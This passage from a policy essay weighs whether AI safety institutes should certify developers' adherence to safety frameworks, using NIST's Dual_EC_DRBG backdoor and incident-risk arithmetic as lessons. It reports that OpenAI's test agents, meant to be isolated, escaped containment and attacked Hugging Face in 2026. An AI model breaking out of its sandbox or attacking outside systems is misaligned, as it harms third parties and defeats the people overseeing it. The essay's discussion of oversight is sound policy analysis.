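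The main reason, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is that the science is "too nascent" for outside tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe. A model can do badly on a test and still be dangerous, because users can improve it later with better instructions, extra training or additional software. The institute admitted that its tests were a long way from showing the most a determined person could get out of a model. The developer in the hospital example had this problem when it tested its model without hacking software.

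The American institute has been just as careful. After a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as "an indication of whether any evaluated AI system or subcomponent thereof is safe". They added that tests of an updated version might turn out differently. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in 2025 and recently renamed it again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's current jobs, which include voluntary agreements with developers, tests of dangerous capabilities and assessments of foreign models, but not certification.

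Neither institute appears to have published an assessment of whether a developer followed its safety framework. The closest they have come is testing safeguards. According to OpenAI, both institutes tried to get around its protections against biological misuse. These tests show whether a safeguard works, which matters for adequacy, but checking adherence would mostly mean reading a company's records.

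The institutes' scientific objection is therefore weaker against a certificate of adherence than against a certificate of safety. An examiner can confirm that a developer ran ten promised tests even if nobody knows how much those tests prove.

### What they could lose

Developers let UK AISI test their models voluntarily, and it can easily lose that access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic didn't provide its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Britain's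 AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

The episode is evidence that access is fragile, but it doesn't show that certificates endanger access, because nobody had certified anything. Certification would, however, give developers new reasons to withhold models. A company that expected UK AISI to refuse or suspend its certificate could stop cooperating, unless Parliament made cooperation compulsory. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could test so many models because of "trusted relationships".

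The institutes also compete with AI companies for researchers. People who joined to study new models might leave if they spent most of their time reading compliance records, and others might leave after a scandal. Foreign partners could also stop relying on the institutes, just as foreign aviation regulators stopped waiting for the FAA's judgment on the 737 MAX.

CAISI's political support is already uncertain. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about the center, citing a Wall Street Journal report that the White House was reining it in. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Two White House officials had already been helping to manage the center for about six months. An agency this closely controlled would find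 it hard to refuse a certificate to a company the president favored, and outsiders might doubt the certificates it did issue. CAISI's mandate adds to the difficulty because it includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The public would lose most if a failed certification also damaged trust in CAISI's warnings. Suppose CAISI certifies a developer, one of the developer's models causes a disaster, and a year later CAISI finds that another company's model can help amateurs make a nerve agent. If officials have stopped trusting CAISI, they may ignore that finding.

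### A back door in a NIST standard

CAISI's parent body, NIST, has already lost trust in this way. Computers need random numbers to make the secret keys that protect messages and payments, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard that approved several methods for generating these numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, had contributed one of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG.

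The method uses two fixed, public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s, publishes the point sQ as its output, and uses sP to make its next secret. Working backward from sQ to s is practically impossible. But suppose the person who chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can multiply the output by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

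The result reveals the generator's next secret, and therefore every later output. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly that the standard's points could hide such a back door, but they couldn't show that anybody knew d.

In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a back door in the method. That autumn, NIST advised people to stop using it, according to a timeline by Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer. NIST later removed the method from the standard.

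NIST then asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to investigate with the help of seven outside experts. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), records how the mistake happened. Cryptographers had raised the possibility of a back door while the standard was still in preparation. NIST responded by adding instructions for generating other points, but it recommended the original ones. It made no further changes because the Defense Department was already using the method and NIST thought a back door unlikely. NIST's staff told the experts that NIST had asked whether the method contained a back door, when it should have asked whether to approve a method that could contain one.

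NIST also ran a program that validated security products against its standards, much as an AI certifier would check a developer against its framework. More than 50 validated products included Dual_EC_DRBG. To get that method validated, a company had to include the suspect points, even if it had also generated safer ones. Each validation could therefore have been correct while the product remained vulnerable to anyone who knew d.

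The committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers, involve outside experts, develop standards openly and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. NIST had concentrated on the methods its staff understood best and relied on the NSA for this method. During the review, NIST said it would start crediting all of the NSA's contributions in the standards themselves. It had also published a draft of its process for developing standards, which it had never written down. NIST sent the committee a formal response (NIST, 2015).

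Threatpost reported that Ron Rivest, one of the experts, thought that few users might have been harmed but that the damage to NIST's credibility was "considerable". One bad method had cast doubt on other work that might have been sound, and Rivest wanted a critical review of every other standard NIST had developed with the NSA.

NIST did recover much of its standing. In 2024, after years of open international competition, it published encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers, and large technology companies have adopted them. But NIST had been setting encryption standards since the 1970s, and federal agencies had to use them. The AI institutes date from 2023 and depend much more on voluntary cooperation, so they might not get the same chance to recover.

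### Why even a careful certifier will probably face an incident

NIST made a mistake, but a certifier can also lose trust without making one. Suppose an institute certifies ten developers for five years and never issues a wrong certificate. Each developer still has a 2 percent chance of a serious incident every year, because following a framework doesn't remove all risk. If the incidents are independent, the chance that the institute gets through all 50 developer-years without one is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36 percent. The chance of at least one incident is therefore:

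1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

| Yearly risk for each developer | Chance of at least one incident in five years | Average number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 0.25 |
| 2% | 64% | 1 |
| 4% | 87% | 2 |

To keep the chance below 10 percent, the institute would need developers with a yearly risk of about 0.2 percent or less. Nobody knows the true figure, which depends on how bad an incident has to be to count.

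The incidents may not be independent either, since developers borrow each other's methods. In the extreme case, all ten developers share the same flaw, and either all have an incident in the same year or none do. At 2 percent a year, the chance of any incident in five years falls to about 10 percent, but if one did happen, the institute would have to explain ten failures at once.

An incident is also weak evidence that certification doesn't work. Suppose there are ten certified developers, and certification halves each one's yearly risk of an incident from 4 percent to 2 percent. Over five years, it prevents one incident on average, but another still happens, and the public sees only the one that happens. The chance of at least one incident in that time is 64 percent if certification halves the risk and 87 percent if it does nothing. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally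 likely should therefore respond to an incident by raising the probability that certification does nothing from 50 percent to only about 58 percent (0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.64)). Most politicians would react more strongly than that in the week after a disaster.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test case because it involved a leading developer with a published safety framework. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that they were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated.

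Suppose CAISI had examined OpenAI in June and found that it was keeping every promise in its framework. The table lists four statements CAISI might have considered signing.

| Possible statement in June | Could CAISI have signed it honestly? | What readers would have thought in late August |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran the tests its framework requires before each release | Yes, after checking the records | Still true, but irrelevant to an escape during testing |
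| OpenAI followed its own rules for isolating agents during tests | Yes, if it had such rules and CAISI checked them | Perhaps still true, in which case the rules were too weak |
| OpenAI's isolation of its test agents is secure | Only with tests far beyond an adherence check | False |
| OpenAI's models are safe | No | False, and ruinous for CAISI |

An ordinary adherence check would most likely lead to the first statement, which would have missed the danger. The agents broke out during a test of hacking skills. Safety frameworks call for such tests, so CAISI might even have counted them in OpenAI's favor.

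The second statement would have been more useful, since an examiner checking the isolation rules might have noticed that they were inadequate. But it would have looked worse in August, because CAISI would have inspected the precautions that failed. Certifiers therefore have a reason to avoid examining the most dangerous parts of a developer's work.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the incident (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). If the old rules were the problem, a certificate that OpenAI had followed them would have been accurate but of little use to Hugging Face. Most people would have remembered only that the government had certified OpenAI a month before its agents attacked another company.

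### Wording and expiry dates

A certifier can protect itself most easily by wording its certificate narrowly. In the hospital example, CAISI could write that its examiners read 12 of the 40 test logs for two named models, covering January to June, and found no departure from version 3 of the developer's framework. It could add that they didn't judge whether the tests were good enough and didn't examine any later model. That is much safer than writing "the developer follows its framework", which CAISI couldn't know from 12 logs.

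Exact wording helps lawyers and other experts more than it helps the public, because a developer can put "government certified" in an advertisement and leave the limits to a footnote. California's law already disclaims any state endorsement of an audited AI system. A legislature could go further and forbid developers to mention a certificate without stating its scope in the same place. The institutes would also have to give up some of their present disclaimers. UK AISI can decline to vouch for the accuracy of informal feedback, but it would have to vouch for a certificate for the certificate to have any value.

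An expiry date stops people from relying on old findings. But a year is too long, since a developer could release several major unexamined models in that time. Certificates should also expire early when something important changes. *Early lessons* suggests repeating tests after a major update, when a model overtakes the previous best, or when outsiders find new ways to use models. The free hacking software in the hospital example would count as a new way to use the model. UK AISI estimated that its quickest round of tests would take one to two weeks, including the report, and its most thorough round several weeks. It could therefore renew certificates quickly only if it had many more staff or examined fewer developers.

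A product can stay in use after its certificate expires, though. NIST told the experts reviewing Dual_EC_DRBG that old methods can remain in systems long after it withdraws them. Customers may likewise keep using a certified model for years, and someone would have to tell them that the certificate no longer applied.

### Published evidence and stated failure rates

Publishing the evidence would let outsiders find mistakes and, after an incident, see what the certifier had checked, but the institutes can't publish everything. UK AISI keeps its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for its tests, and some of its results could help criminals. CAISI found a partial solution when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to NIST, CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't choose the ones that gave the result it wanted.

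A certifier could document a developer's adherence to its safety framework without revealing how to misuse a model, by listing the promises it checked, the share of records it read and the violations it found. It should also have to answer serious objections in writing, because publicity alone may not be enough. NIST kept the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard for six years after Shumow and Ferguson publicly warned that it might contain a back door.

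A certifier could also state how often it expects to be wrong. If one of the 40 logs in the example records a violation and CAISI reads 12 at random, it has a 70 percent chance of missing the violation. If four logs record violations, it has about a 22 percent chance of missing them all. Readers would learn far more from these figures than from "we sampled the records", and publishing them would give the certifier a good reason to read more logs.

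In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a more ambitious scheme. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate for an AI system and the conditions under which that limit applies. Examiners would then estimate the system's failure rate by feeding it many slightly altered inputs. Anyone could later repeat the test against the same limit, and the result would confirm or defeat the certificate. This would make it much clearer whether the certifier had been wrong or just unlucky.

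The method suits an automatic braking system better than a general-purpose model under attack, because it measures random failures and doesn't account for people who deliberately search for inputs that cause failures. A safeguard that works on 999 of 1,000 random requests may still be useless if criminals can find and share the one that gets past it.

Levy and Perl were inspired by aviation, where they say no commercial crash has ever been attributed to a failure of software certified under the main industry standard. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit that claim only because MCAS, the flight-control software involved, did what its written requirements specified. Those requirements were flawed, and a low measured failure rate wouldn't have revealed the flaw.

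An institute also could not quickly measure the failure rate the public cares about most, the chance that a certified developer causes a disaster. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk was below 2 percent, it would need about 149 developer-years without a disaster. With ten certified developers, that would take 15 years, and by then the early results would be about models no longer in use.

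### Suspension powers and a separate certifier

A certifier that can't suspend a certificate has to stand by it during a crisis. After the Hugging Face attack, more than five weeks passed between OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible and the publication of the main reports on August 26. If CAISI had left a certificate in force for those weeks, it would have looked indifferent. But if the certificate covered only whether OpenAI followed its safety framework, and OpenAI had followed it, CAISI might have had no grounds to withdraw the certificate.

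The law should therefore let a certifier suspend a certificate after a serious incident without first finding anyone at fault. Developers would have to report incidents to the certifier promptly, and the certifier would have to finish its inquiry by a deadline so that suspension didn't become punishment without a hearing. The certifier could use this power more freely if suspension only took away a piece of evidence, rather than exposing the developer to lawsuits as it would in Ball's scheme.

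The institutes could also leave certification to a regulator. UK AISI or CAISI would test models and share the results with the regulator, which would examine the developer's records and sign the certificate. If a certified developer had an incident, the regulator would take most of the blame and the institute could continue its research. The institute would also be freer to publish bad news about a certified company, since it wouldn't be contradicting its own certificate.

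Separating testing from certification wouldn't fully protect the institute's access to models, because developers would know that they could lose their certificate over a bad result. It could also repeat NIST's mistake of relying on another body's expertise for what it signed. An AI regulator would therefore need enough experts of its own to notice when an institute's tests were too easy.

### The cost of refusing to certify

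An institute can be blamed for a disaster even if it refuses to certify developers. If UK AISI tests a model before release and the model then causes a disaster, people will ask why it didn't stop the release or warn them, and a disclaimer from 2024 won't satisfy many of them. Developers already tell the public that the institutes test their products, and OpenAI says its work with both institutes has led to real improvements in security. The institutes therefore already bear some of the risk that a certificate would bring, but they don't control how developers describe their testing, whereas a certifier would control the wording of its certificate.

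People can also mistake silence for approval. The experts who reviewed NIST's standards worried that if they didn't comment on a standard, readers would assume they had approved it, and they agreed to add disclaimers to their reports. An institute that tests a model and publishes nothing has the same problem.

The claim that the science is too young will also become harder to defend over time, especially for adherence, where it was never very strong. If an institute can check whether a company kept its promises but declines because the company might later have an accident, it puts its own reputation ahead of the public's need to know.

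This is a good argument for publishing findings about adherence, but a weaker one for giving them legal force. UK AISI or CAISI could begin by reporting which promises a developer had kept, which it had broken and which were too vague to check. The institute would still risk publishing a report that turned out to be wrong. But after an incident, an institute that had publicly criticized a developer's vague promises would be in a much better position than one that had only certified that the developer kept them.
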